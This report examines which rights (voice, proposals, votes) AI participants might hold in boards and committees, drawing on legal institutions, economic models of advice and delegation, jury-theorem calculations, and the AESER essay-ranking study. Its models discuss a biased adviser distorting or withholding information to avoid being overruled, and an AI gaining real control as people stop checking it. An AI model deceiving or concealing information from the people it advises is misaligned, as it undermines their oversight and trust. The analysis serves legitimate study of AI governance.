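# Voice and decision rights for AI participants in collective deliberation

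## The rights a participant can hold in a group decision

In collective deliberation, the members of a group exchange information and arguments to prepare for a joint decision. Company boards, legislatures, courts and citizens' assemblies all do this, and in each of them the people who may speak differ somewhat from those who may decide. AI systems have begun to join such groups. They typically advise or draft text for others to approve, but at least one, SKAI, votes on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. Whoever writes the rules for an AI participant must choose which rights to grant it. Human institutions have long made similar choices, and their rules are a useful place to start.

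### One decision, from the agenda to the signature

In a hypothetical company, a board of seven directors must decide whether to buy a smaller supplier. The chief executive, who is not a director, wants the purchase and asks the chair to put it on the agenda. The company secretary sends out a valuation, a draft contract and a report on the supplier's debts. Anyone who does not receive these papers will have little to contribute, so access to them is already a right worth having.

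An investment bank presents its valuation at the meeting. An investor's representative, who attends without a vote, asks why the price has risen since the spring. One director moves an amendment to cap the price, and the board approves the amended purchase by four votes to three. A lender with a contractual right to refuse any large acquisition raises no objection. The chief executive signs, and over the following months her staff carry out the merger, making hundreds of small choices that the board never sees.

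The bank and the investor's representative had *voice*, the right to put analysis, arguments or objections before a group that is deciding. The chief executive and the director who proposed the cap each had a *proposal right*, the right to draft or select the options on which others then decide. The seven directors and the lender each had a *decision right*, a right that, when used, helps settle the matter with binding effect. The familiar form is a vote. The lender's veto is another, since the lender could stop the purchase but could not make it happen. Sole authority over a question is also a decision right, and the chief executive nearly had that over any details the board left to her.

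A participant can hold one of these rights without the others. The bank's analysts speak but leave before the vote. A law firm may draft the resolution, and so determine what the directors can approve, without attending the meeting. A shareholder who votes on a merger by post decides without speaking. A veto can also be used without speaking. Under the model investors' rights agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, the American industry body (NVCA, 2025), the company may not grant later investors certain rights to have their shares registered for public sale unless a defined group of existing holders consents in writing. Those holders need not attend a meeting or give a reason.

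A right on paper does not determine who controls the outcome. If two of the four directors in a board's majority approved a purchase only because they trusted a bank's figure, the board kept its formal authority (the recognised right to decide), but the bank held some of the real authority (effective control over what is decided).

### The company board observer

Investors in young companies often receive the right to send an observer to board meetings. Under the NVCA text, an investor that keeps an agreed minimum of preferred shares may send a representative to every meeting "in a nonvoting observer capacity". The company must give the observer the same notices, minutes and other materials as the directors, and the observer must keep them confidential. The company may exclude the observer if attendance would endanger its legal privilege, expose trade secrets or do competitive harm, or if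 the investor may have a conflict of interest in the subject. The right ends just before the company goes public.

The clause does not mention a right to speak, but observers do speak. In *The Board Observer*, a memorandum for the law firm Skadden, Gasaway and Winter describe observers who ask pointed questions and weigh in on key deliberations. An observer's access therefore rests on contract, while their voice may rest only on boardroom custom. Drafters are more explicit about voting. Advice in Business Law Today is to state in the agreement that the observer has no vote on the board or its committees, does not count towards the quorum and holds no veto.

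Founders and investors often both prefer a board seat without a vote. Founders do not want to give up board seats, so the lead investor in a funding round may get a director while the others settle for an observer or quarterly updates. An investor with an observer gains influence without a director's fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty to the company. Another reason to choose an observer is that the Clayton Act forbids one investor to place directors on the boards of two competitors. Gasaway and Winter report that in January 2025 American competition authorities argued that this ban should also apply to observers.

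In a survey of venture capital funds for the fourth quarter of 2023, 82% reported using board observers. Packin and Alon-Beck's *Board Observers* describes the role as "control without formal control". Its best-known example is Microsoft, which took a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024 under regulatory scrutiny.

An American appeals court has ruled that influence of this kind does not amount to power. Tibet Pharmaceuticals had told investors, in the registration statement for its share offering, that two non-voting observers might "significantly influence the outcome of matters submitted to the Board". The shares collapsed, and buyers sued the observers, claiming that they performed functions similar to a director's. The trial judge let the claim proceed, reasoning that the two arguably had more influence than any single director, who could cast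 only one vote. Hardiman (2019), writing for the appeals court in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, reversed that ruling because the observers could not vote, their loyalty lay with the bank that placed the shares, and shareholders could not vote them out. He wrote that the possibility of influence "is not a grant of power at all", even if the influence turns out to be significant.

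One judge dissented, and the ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. The court looked only at the wording of the registration statement, so it decided what counts as a director's power under one statute and left open how much the two men influenced the board. British law gives more weight to conduct. It treats a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to following as a shadow director, with many of a director's duties and liabilities. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), an observer with extremely pervasive influence could be one.

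### Non-voting delegates in the US House of Representatives

Five delegates and a resident commissioner sit in the U.S. House of Representatives for the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and four other territories. On the floor they have nearly every right except the vote. They may debate, sponsor bills, raise points of order and make any motion open to a Member except the motion to reconsider. According to the House manual, a delegate once moved an impeachment. Their right to make proposals is also limited, because they may not sign a discharge petition, which a majority of Members can use to force a bill out of committee.

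Delegates join standing committees in the same way as Members and have the same powers there. They can question witnesses, offer amendments, vote, accrue seniority and chair a committee (Hudiburg, 2022, *Parliamentary Rights of the Delegates and Resident Commissioner from Puerto Rico*). A delegate can therefore help decide which bills go to the full House but cannot vote on them there.

The Committee of the Whole, in which all the Members sit as one large committee, falls between these two settings. The current rules let delegates vote there, on a condition directly relevant to AI participants. The chair applies a "but for" test, which asks whether the result would have been different had the delegates not voted. If so, their votes were pivotal, and the House votes again at once without them. Opponents challenged the original 1993 rule as unconstitutional, but the federal appeals court in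 Washington upheld it in *Michel v. Anderson* (1994) because the second vote made the delegates' votes "merely symbolic".

The second vote has rarely mattered. Hudiburg counts four decisive occasions, three in 1993 and 1994 and one in 2009. Only one, among the first three, ended in a different result when the House voted again. The House has withdrawn the right twice and restored it twice, most recently in 2019.

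The delegates lack a floor vote because of the legal status of their seats, not because of any doubt about their competence or loyalty. They represent territories and a federal district rather than states, and their offices, unlike those of Members, come from statute rather than the Constitution.

### The Advocate General of the EU Court of Justice

In the Court of Justice, the highest court of the European Union, judges decide cases and Advocates General advise on them. Article 252 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*) requires an Advocate General to make "reasoned submissions" in open court, "with complete impartiality and independence". The submission, known as an Opinion, sets out a full legal solution to the case. When Advocate General Ćapeta proposed that the Court reject a National Assembly's challenge to an EU measure,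 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) included its standard note in the announcement that the Opinion does not bind the Court and that the judges were only then beginning to deliberate.

An Advocate General's Opinion is a strong form of voice because the rules guarantee it, the public can read it, and it reaches the judges before they decide. But according to an account published by the research centre CVCE, Advocates General are more open to criticism and pressure than the judges, because they give their Opinions in a personal capacity and without the secrecy that protects the judges' deliberations.

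The post dates back to the drafting of the Treaty of Rome. According to a briefing for the European Parliament, the French delegation fiercely opposed dissenting opinions by judges, and the new office gave individual legal views another outlet. That history helps to explain why the officer has no vote. An officer who published a view and then voted would reveal one vote in a secret deliberation, and might write a more cautious Opinion to keep colleagues' support.

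The same person can advise in some cases and judge in others. In October 2024 the Court of Justice transferred some of its work, including questions on VAT and customs, to the General Court, the EU's lower court. The General Court's judges now elect Advocates General from among themselves. Stancu (2026), in *The transfer to the General Court of part of the jurisdiction*, describes three Advocates General who assist the chambers hearing these cases but remain separate from them. They serve for three years, renewable once, and do not sit as judges in any of these cases during that time, according to EU Law Live's *The (new) role of the Advocate General at the General Court*.

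Being present while others decide can also matter. French administrative courts once allowed a comparable officer, the *commissaire du gouvernement*, to take part in the judges' deliberations. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Kress v. France* (2001), France replaced this officer with a *rapporteur public*, who may not take part. An AI assistant that stays on while a committee decides raises the same issue.

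### Four capacities for an AI system

Researchers who build AI tools for groups usually sort them by what the tool does to the conversation. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, distinguishes moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. Sorting them by whom they act for and which rights they hold shows more clearly who decides. On that basis, an AI system can take part as an adviser, a mediator, a person's representative, or a member in its own name.

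An AI adviser's only right is voice. It may brief one participant before the meeting, as in the "epistemic assistant" role that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes, or present its analysis to everyone. An adviser has an *advisory seat* when a body gives it a recognised place with voice but no vote. The closest human equivalent is a board observer.

An AI mediator drafts or combines statements for a group without taking a side. It still holds a proposal right, because the group votes on or amends the mediator's text. Even a mediator that is neutral towards the parties can do harm through this right. *Agora* (2026) notes earlier concerns that language models that cluster and summarise public input could misrepresent people and concentrate too much power over interpretation in one place.

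An AI representative takes part in a deliberation on behalf of a particular person. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that however fast a mediator works, people must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. A representative does this work for them. It has no rights of its own and exercises those of the person it represents, so the rules must specify which of that person's rights it may use. The House of Representatives, for example, sets the limit at voting, which no one else may do for a Member. It relaxed this ban during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Members still had to appoint a proxy by signed letter. The proxy had to be another Member and could act for no more than ten colleagues at once.

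An AI member takes part in its own name, and its vote, if it has one, counts as its own. People resist this role most readily, often over accountability. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) reports that students from business, technology and design, asked what roles they wanted an AI to play in their teams, liked the idea of a strategic adviser, a translator between disciplines and a challenger of settled views. One business student objected to treating the AI as a team member because it cannot take responsibility for its words. "A consultant does not need to be responsible for our decision", the student said, but a team member does. The study covered only a handful of students, but the appeals court in the Tibet Pharmaceuticals case drew a similar connection when it tied a director's vote to duties and to the risk of removal.

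The same students wanted one AI that could switch between roles, and real products may well work that way. A system that begins as a mediator becomes an adviser if it recommends an option at someone's request, but it still drafts the group's text.

### What withholding the vote is for

The reasons for denying a vote to observers, delegates and Advocates General apply unevenly to AI systems. An AI adviser resembles the observer if the company that built it has a stake in the outcome. It resembles the delegate if the objection is that only certain people belong to the deciding group, in which case better judgement would not earn it a vote. An Advocate General's lack of a vote, by contrast, protects their freedom to speak bluntly, because they take no part in the decision.

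Giving a participant a voice but no vote also has disadvantages. The participant cannot block a mistake, even one it clearly foresaw, and the majority can ignore its objection without replying. The group may also lose track of what influenced its decision. Because votes can be counted, the House can identify when its delegates' votes decided a result and vote again, but there is no such test for an argument that changed members' minds before the vote.

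Whether to withhold the vote from an AI participant depends on whether doing so keeps the decision with the humans who are meant to make it, and on what the group loses as a result.

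## What theory says about advice, authority and votes

Economists have long studied decisions in which one party knows the facts and another has the right to decide. Their models can show how often the decision-maker gets her way and how much a bad decision harms her. Most of this work concerns managers, experts and jurors, but the models can also describe an AI adviser because they define each participant only by what it knows, wants and may do.

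### How an adviser gains real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a decision-maker and an adviser who must choose among several projects. The projects look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and some are bad enough that picking one at random is worse than doing nothing. Each party's effort determines its probability of learning what every project is worth. The adviser then recommends its own favourite, which on average brings the decision-maker a fraction α of what her own favourite would.

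If the decision-maker has learned what each option is worth, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the adviser proposes, because the proposal is worth something on average and any other choice would be a guess. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. She still has the formal authority to refuse, but the adviser has the real authority.

Suppose that the decision-maker learns the projects' values with probability 0.3, the adviser learns them with probability 0.9, and α is 0.8. Her favourite goes ahead in 30% of cases and the adviser's in 63% (0.7 × 0.9). In the remaining 7%, neither is informed and nothing happens. She receives 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.8, or 0.804 of the best possible value. If she handed over the formal right and both worked as hard as before, she would receive 0.75. The difference comes entirely from the 27% of cases in which both are informed, because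 in all other cases the outcome is the same whoever holds the formal right.

Formal authority is therefore valuable only if the decision-maker informs herself, and a better adviser gives her less reason to do so. In the model, her gain from becoming informed is (1 − αe) times the value of her favourite project, where e is the probability that the adviser is informed. If α is 0.9, the gain is 55% of that value when the adviser is informed half the time, and 10% when the adviser is always informed. An AI adviser that becomes more reliable can thus gain real authority without any change in the rules, and the people who stop checking it may be acting sensibly.

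According to Aghion and Tirole, overload and urgency, among other conditions, also have this effect. For instance, directors who wait for the annual report before they look into a company's affairs usually have little choice but to approve it.

The adviser may also have a reason to withhold information from the decision-maker. Aghion and Tirole consider an adviser with information that would make the projects easier to investigate. An adviser with formal authority always gains from sharing it, since a better-informed partner can fill in when the adviser knows nothing. An adviser without formal authority may lose by sharing it, because the decision-maker will then overrule the adviser more often, and so shares less than one with authority when adviser and decision-maker want very different things.

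### Why a biased adviser's messages are coarse

Aghion and Tirole's decision-maker knows either everything or nothing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel ask how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser whose claims she cannot check. Suppose a city council must set the budget for a flood barrier. The right budget, t, lies between 0 and 1 (in units of, say, €100 million), and every value is equally likely. Only the adviser knows t. If the council spends a, its loss is (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser would like the council to spend t + b, and its loss is (a − t − b)². Here b is the adviser's bias, the gap between the budget it prefers and the one the council would choose if it also knew t. The council knows b. Economists call the adviser's messages *cheap talk*, because sending them adds nothing to the adviser's loss and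 nobody can verify them.

The council cannot trust an exact report from a biased adviser. If the council believed every figure, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 who knew that the right budget was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the council subtracted 0.1 from each report to correct for the bias, the adviser would add 0.2 instead.

A vague report can be trusted, because with only a few messages available, exaggerating means overshooting. Suppose that the adviser says only "low" or "high", with "low" meaning that t is below some boundary x. On hearing "low", the council spends x/2, the middle of the range from 0 to x. On hearing "high", it spends (x + 1)/2. For the adviser to have no reason to lie on either side of the boundary, it must be indifferent between the two budgets when t equals x. Its preferred budget at that point, x + b, must therefore lie exactly halfway between them:

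x + b = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the council spends either 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that t is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers 0.15 and says "low" if t is lower, and prefers 0.65 and says "high" if t is higher. "High" covers a range more than twice as wide as "low", so the adviser's messages are less precise at the high end, where it would most like to exaggerate.

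With more messages, the same condition applies at every boundary, so each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 12b. When b is 0.1, that is 1.2, but the total length available is only 1, so an adviser with this bias can credibly use at most two messages. Once b reaches 0.25, the adviser can't credibly use even two, and the council learns nothing.

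Crawford and Sobel proved that this pattern of ranges holds far beyond the flood-barrier example. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a correct proof of the same theorem. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, adds that communication can always fail completely, even between parties who want the same thing. If the council ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make them informative, so the council is right to ignore them. The figures below assume the most informative exchange possible.

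This mistrust also hurts the adviser. At a bias of 0.1, the adviser's expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to telling the truth.

### Listening, delegating and setting a ceiling

The council could instead let the adviser set the budget, either freely or up to a ceiling. The table gives the council's expected loss under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.3 |
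|---|---|---|
| Council decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Council listens, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Adviser decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Adviser decides up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

When the council knows only that t lies in a range of length L, it spends the middle amount, and its expected loss (the average squared error) is L²/12. Without advice the range has length 1, so the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With a bias of 0.1, t falls in the low range with probability 0.3 and in the high range with probability 0.7, so the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. With a bias of 0.3, the adviser's messages carry no information, so the expected loss is again 0.083.

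An adviser who can spend any amount, even more than 1, always spends t + b. The council's loss is then always b², which is 0.010 when b = 0.1 and 0.090 when b = 0.3.

A similar argument gives the best ceiling. A ceiling c makes a difference only when t is above c − b, because for lower t the adviser would choose a budget below c anyway. The budget is c for all those higher values of t, so c should be the middle of the range from c − b to 1, which makes it 1 − b. The council still loses b² when the ceiling makes no difference. In the top range, which has length 2b, it spends the middle amount and loses only b²/3 on average. The overall average loss is b² − (4/3)b³, which is 0.0087 for b = 0.1 and 0.054 for b = 0.3.

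The comparison between listening and full delegation follows Dessein's (2002) *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, which shows that a decision-maker does better to delegate to an informed adviser than to listen, as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to her uncertainty. In the flood-barrier example, the limit is a bias of about 0.289, where b² reaches 1/12. Below 0.25, where some informative talk is possible, delegation is always better. With two messages, the council's loss is b² + 1/48, which exceeds the loss of b² under delegation however small the bias.

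The relative advantage of delegation grows as the bias shrinks. At a bias of 0.01, the adviser can use seven messages, and the loss is 0.0033 from listening and 0.0001 from delegating. Listening does worse because vague messages lose information about every possible budget, while the adviser's own choice is off by only 0.01.

The ceiling matters more as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.3, the adviser's advice is worthless, but the council can still use the adviser's knowledge by letting it spend anything up to 0.7. When the right budget is below 0.4, the adviser overspends by 0.3. When the right budget is higher, the adviser spends 0.7. Delegating with the best ceiling is better for the council than deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the best ceiling is 0.5, which is what the council would have spent without advice.

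A right to reject the adviser's choice afterwards is a poor substitute for a ceiling fixed in advance. Dessein found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One explanation is that an adviser who expects a review must again consider what each proposal reveals and how the decision-maker will respond, which a fixed ceiling makes unnecessary.

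Giving an adviser control of one decision can also change what it reveals about another. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) shows that when two activities complement each other, sharing control in this way can improve the adviser's communication enough to make up for the lost control. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

Many committees accept or reject a proposal rather than choose a number, and an adviser to such a committee can have as much influence as a decision-maker. According to *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed decision-maker who receives informative advice ends up with the same outcome as one who delegates. The adviser recommends some projects that the decision-maker would refuse if she had the same information, but enough of the other recommended projects are good that following the advice is still her best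 policy. An AI adviser to a board that votes yes or no and has no information of its own would in effect decide.

### What can justify voice alone

With a bias of 0.1, a council that makes the decision itself loses three times as much as one that lets the adviser decide. Anyone who wants an AI system with a small, known bias to advise but not decide therefore needs a reason that the flood-barrier example leaves out.

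These calculations assume that the council knows the adviser's bias, which it may not. If the bias is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1, free delegation produces an average loss of 0.034, more than three times as much as before. A spending ceiling of 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.022, but it protects only against overspending. If the rare large bias is towards spending too little, the loss with the ceiling is about 0.033. All these losses are well below the 0.083 that the council loses without advice, so a modest chance of a large bias is a reason to limit an AI's authority rather than ignore what it knows.

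Uncertainty about the adviser's aims can also make talk more useful. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested this in a laboratory. A manager had to choose among three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, each one's best project paid the other least. The manager could decide after receiving a message from the worker, or delegate the choice to the worker, with the option of excluding some projects first. In theory, a manager who delegated should leave all three projects open when the fourth situation was less than 30% likely, exclude one when it was between 30% and about 48% likely, and leave only one when it was more likely than that.

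The managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as conflict became more likely. Many managers instead kept the decision and listened to the workers, and this choice showed no significant steady relationship with how well the parties' interests matched. Listening worked better than the simplest theory predicted. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed, and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that even a few managers who take messages at face value may give strategic workers a reason to keep their messages informative. The workers were people, though, and an AI system might be more or less honest.

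The comparison changes when the council can check the adviser's evidence. Sobel describes senders who can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the flood-barrier adviser has engineering records it cannot forge, and the council assumes the lowest budget consistent with whatever it sees. An adviser who knows that the right figure is 0.8 will prove it, because hiding the records would lead to a smaller budget. An adviser at 0.7 can then no longer gain by being mistaken for one at 0.8, so it discloses too, and so on down the scale. The council learns t exactly and loses nothing, which beats even the best ceiling. This works only if the council knows which way the adviser leans, knows that the records exist, and has someone read them. Under those conditions, voice alone is the best arrangement, and the council gains more from requiring evidence than from any right to reject proposals.

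The council's members may also know things the adviser does not, such as which streets residents would agree to have dug up. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that talk can then be better than delegation, because the council can combine the adviser's information with its own.

The loss figures also leave out accountability. Residents can vote out a council that wastes their money but not its adviser, a difference that also mattered in the Tibet Pharmaceuticals ruling. A council might reasonably accept somewhat worse budgets to keep the decision with people whom residents can remove. In the model, that choice adds about 0.02 to the loss at a bias of 0.1, but the model cannot show whether accountability is worth the extra loss.

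Human effort is harder to assess, because people may put in less of it whether an AI decides or only advises. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an organisation that can give a decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices may match the organisation's aims more closely, but the employee has less reason to put in the work of learning which option is best if the AI will decide. When the organisation needs that effort, it becomes more likely to give the employee authority. It also becomes more willing to invest less in the AI's reliability, or even to adopt an AI that may be biased, because the employee's judgement can contribute more when the AI is less dependable.

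This supports keeping the decision with people, but it gives weaker support to the assumption that giving an excellent AI a voice solves the problem. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the decision-maker has less reason to investigate as her adviser improves, even though she keeps formal authority. To preserve human effort, an organisation may also have to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's.

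### Counting votes

The models so far have a single decision-maker, but committees vote. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter finds it independently with the same probability, above one half. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time, and among 101 about 98%.

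Now suppose one of the five voters is an AI that is right with probability 0.8, while the four humans are each right with probability 0.6. If all votes count equally, the group is right when the AI is right and at least two humans agree with it, or when the AI is wrong and at least three humans outvote it. The first case has probability 0.8 × 0.8208 and the second 0.2 × 0.4752, which add up to 0.752. The group does better than five humans but worse than the AI alone, because the humans outvote the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

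Weighting the votes by reliability solves this. A voter with accuracy 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right, and one with accuracy 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. When errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the outset, the odds of voters who agree multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule therefore weights each vote by the logarithm of its odds, which is about 0.41 for each human and 1.39 for the AI. The AI's vote counts as much as 3.4 human votes, so the humans can overrule it only if all four agree. Under this rule, the group is right with probability 0.805.

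That is barely better than the 0.8 the AI achieves alone. All four humans oppose the AI in fewer than 5% of decisions, and when they do, they are right only 56% of the time. If each human's accuracy fell below about 0.586, even their unanimous opposition would be weaker evidence than the AI's single vote, and the best rule would always follow the AI.

The weights also change how often each vote is pivotal. Under equal votes, the AI's vote is pivotal when the humans split two against two, which happens in 35% of decisions, and each human's vote is pivotal in 32%. Under the weighted rule, the AI's vote is pivotal in 84% of decisions and each human's in 9%. The weighted rule therefore gains its extra five percentage points of accuracy by giving the AI almost all the control.

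The weights also depend on how well the AI's accuracy is estimated. If the AI were actually right only 60% of the time but kept its heavy vote, the group would be right 63.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% under equal votes.

All these results assume that members make their mistakes independently. The next table shows what happens if one human copies the AI, or if the humans tend to be wrong when the AI is. In the last column, each human is still right 60% of the time overall, but 65% of the time when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong.

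| Rule | Independent errors | One human copies the AI | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.752 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| AI decides alone | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Weighted votes | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

Copying the AI raises the accuracy of an equal vote, because the person who copies replaces a weaker judgement with a stronger one. If two humans copy, they and the AI form a majority of three, so the AI determines the result even though five votes are cast, and the group is right exactly as often as the AI. Under the weighted rule a single copier is enough, since the four humans can no longer unite against the AI. A body that tracks only its accuracy would see no sign of a problem and might even welcome the result. To detect copying, it would have to compare the members' views before and after they heard the AI.

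Shared errors are worse because they reduce accuracy under both voting rules. They could arise if the humans and the AI relied on the same faulty report. If all the humans then disagreed with the AI, they would be right only 30% of the time, but the weighted rule would still let them outvote it. The group would be slightly more accurate if it let the AI decide alone, and more accurate still if it found members who use different sources.

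The jury theorem also requires a question with a right answer, such as whether a supplier will go bankrupt within a year. There may be no right answer to whether a town should prefer a park to a car park, and if there isn't, the AI's 0.8 probability of being right has no meaning.

### When members talk before they vote

The members in these calculations vote without speaking to each other. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, find that if members can talk freely before they vote, every voting threshold short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. An equilibrium is a pattern of talking and voting in which no member would gain by changing only their own behavior.

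One of their examples has four jurors, each of whom receives a clue that points to the truth three times out of four. Two of the jurors want to convict if the probability of guilt is above 40%, and the other two require 60%. In one outcome, the jury convicts if at least two of the first three jurors have a clue that points to guilt, and the fourth juror, who requires 60%, plays no part.

If two votes are enough to convict, the jurors can reach this outcome without talking. The first three follow their clues, and the fourth always votes to acquit. If conviction takes three votes, the fourth would always have to vote to convict, and she would refuse when her own clue points to innocence. A strategic voter considers only the cases in which her vote decides the verdict, and here that happens only when exactly two of the others vote to convict. Her own clue then leaves the evidence evenly balanced,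 and a 50% probability of guilt is too low for her to convict.

The difficulty disappears if the jurors can communicate before they vote. Suppose they report their clues to a neutral mediator, who tells all four to convict if at least two of the first three report guilt, and otherwise tells all four to acquit. When told to convict, the fourth juror learns only that at least two of the other three clues pointed to guilt. Even if her own clue pointed to innocence, the probability of guilt is 9/14, or 64%, so she is willing to convict. Her vote would not change the outcome anyway, because the other three votes are enough to convict.

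The general proof uses the same device. To reproduce any outcome that a group can reach under one threshold, the members settle the matter in discussion and then all vote for what they decided. Under any rule short of unanimity, no single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. A member's reason to speak truthfully depends on how the discussion turns what she says into a decision, and the threshold does not affect that. Gerardi and Yariv show that the members can do this without a mediator, using one round of public statements.

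Gerardi and Yariv give every speaker a vote, but their construction does not require this. Taking away an AI's vote does not change the set of possible outcomes, as long as the AI can still speak and at least three humans vote under a rule short of unanimity. In the voting example, the four humans reach an accuracy of 0.648 without the AI if they break ties with a coin toss. If everyone wants the right answer, they can hear the AI's judgement, combine it with their own using the log-odds weights, and all vote for the result. This raises their accuracy to 0.805, the same as if the AI had held a heavily weighted vote.

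The theorem concerns what a group could do, which may be quite different from what it does. Members could settle on a pattern in which nobody listens to anyone, and changing the threshold could well affect which pattern they settle on. The theorem also takes the options as given, so it does not cover the power of whoever writes them. And it assumes that talking takes no time or effort, whereas a real committee has limited time and some members speak far more than others.

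Conflicting interests limit what talk can achieve. According to *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007), members whose values may differ will all speak truthfully only if each type of member expects most of the group to share its preferences. A member who expects to be outnumbered has a reason to distort the facts. Odora (2025), in *Deliberation and Voting*, studies voters who agree on the right choice in some circumstances and divide by ideology in others. Once the electorate is large enough, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. Gerardi and Yariv's theorem still holds in such groups, but the outcomes that the voting rules share may make poor use of what members know.

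The theorem can also rely on people voting for an option they dislike because their votes will not change the outcome. Gerardi and Yariv give the example of a jury of twelve in which nine members want to acquit and three want to convict, whatever anyone tells them. If all twelve vote for what they want, the jury convicts when conviction takes three votes and acquits when it takes four. To rule out such cases, Gerardi and Yariv assume that the others' information could persuade any member of either verdict, and that each member's own information sometimes matters. Most standard jury models meet these conditions. A board divided between two investors' nominees may not, and adding a vote for an AI could settle every dispute there.

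The other exception is a unanimity rule, which gives each voter a veto and limits the group to some of the outcomes available under other rules. An AI with a vote could block a proposal that every human member supported, while an AI with voice alone would have to persuade at least one of them to vote against it.

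## An AI with an equal vote in a laboratory group: the AESER study

In 2014 Deep Knowledge, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that an AI would join its board. In practice the AI was an observer, because Hong Kong does not allow non-human directors. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) recount this case in *Competent but Rigid*. In their own study, they put an AI with a full vote on a small committee and watched how people treated it. They wanted to find out where an equal AI member would cause friction, not to argue that AI systems deserve equal rights.

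### The committee and its task

Each of the ten committees had two English teachers and AESER, short for Automated Essay ScorER. Eighteen of the twenty teachers worked in Chinese middle schools and two at a university. Each committee had to rank three stories about patience by American seventh-graders, as the judges of an essay competition might. The researchers chose stories that earlier graders had scored similarly, so that the ranking would not be obvious.

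The committees met by video call and followed the nominal group technique, a procedure meant to draw equal contributions from all members. Each member first scored and ranked the essays silently for 15 minutes. The members then presented their rankings and reasons in random order, taking up to three minutes each, and discussed them for another 15 minutes. Finally, each member submitted a ranking separately. The majority decided each place, so an essay came first if two of the three members put it first. If all three disagreed about a place, the committee would discuss and vote again. A second failure would have left the committee with no result, but this never happened.

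AESER's vote counted the same as a teacher's. It could settle a disagreement between the two teachers by matching one of them, but it could not outvote them when they agreed.

### How AESER spoke

AESER's rankings came from a neural network trained on essays that people had scored. The network gave each essay an overall score and separate scores for content, organisation, style and conventions. Its agreement with the human graders was 0.815, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Another technique estimated how much each sentence had raised or lowered a score, and AESER used these estimates to choose which sentences to quote as its reasons.

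The researchers also trained five versions of the network, which together gave each essay a range of scores. When the ranges for two essays overlapped, AESER reported that it was unsure of their order. They added this feature after participants in a pilot study complained that AESER's flat conclusions sounded like a "reference answer" rather than the view of an equal.

The network could not hold a conversation, so a hidden researcher operated AESER. In this setup, called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants think they are dealing with a machine while a person, the "wizard", does part of its work. Strict rules kept the wizard from adding his own judgement. When a teacher asked a question, the wizard selected the question type on a control panel, and software filled a template with the network's scores and sentences and read it out in a synthetic voice. If no template fitted, he could make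 AESER reply that it did not know.

AESER also asked the teachers questions. Software compiled the questions from differences between AESER's scores and the teachers' scores, and the wizard released one after about five seconds of silence.

AESER could change its vote only when the network had low confidence in its order of two essays and the teachers disagreed with that order. In that case, AESER asked at the end of the discussion whether to swap the two essays, and swapped them if both teachers agreed.

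The researchers compared each teacher's ranking before and after the discussion, analysed recordings of the meetings, and surveyed the teachers on seven-point scales. They then interviewed each pair for about 40 minutes and revealed the wizard at the end.

### One committee's discussion

In the tenth group, a teacher with one year's experience and a colleague with five disagreed about whether Essay C kept to the topic. The less experienced teacher asked AESER for its thoughts on the essay's content, hoping the answer would settle the dispute. The template for that question could only list key sentences, which did not address whether the essay was off-topic, and she concluded that AESER had not understood her.

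The exchange about organisation went better. AESER quoted several sentences to explain a score, and the more experienced teacher noticed that they matched different layers of the story about patience. Her colleague guessed that the essay scored high because of this gradual progression, and she agreed with the score. The teachers worked out this argument themselves from the sentences the network had picked out.

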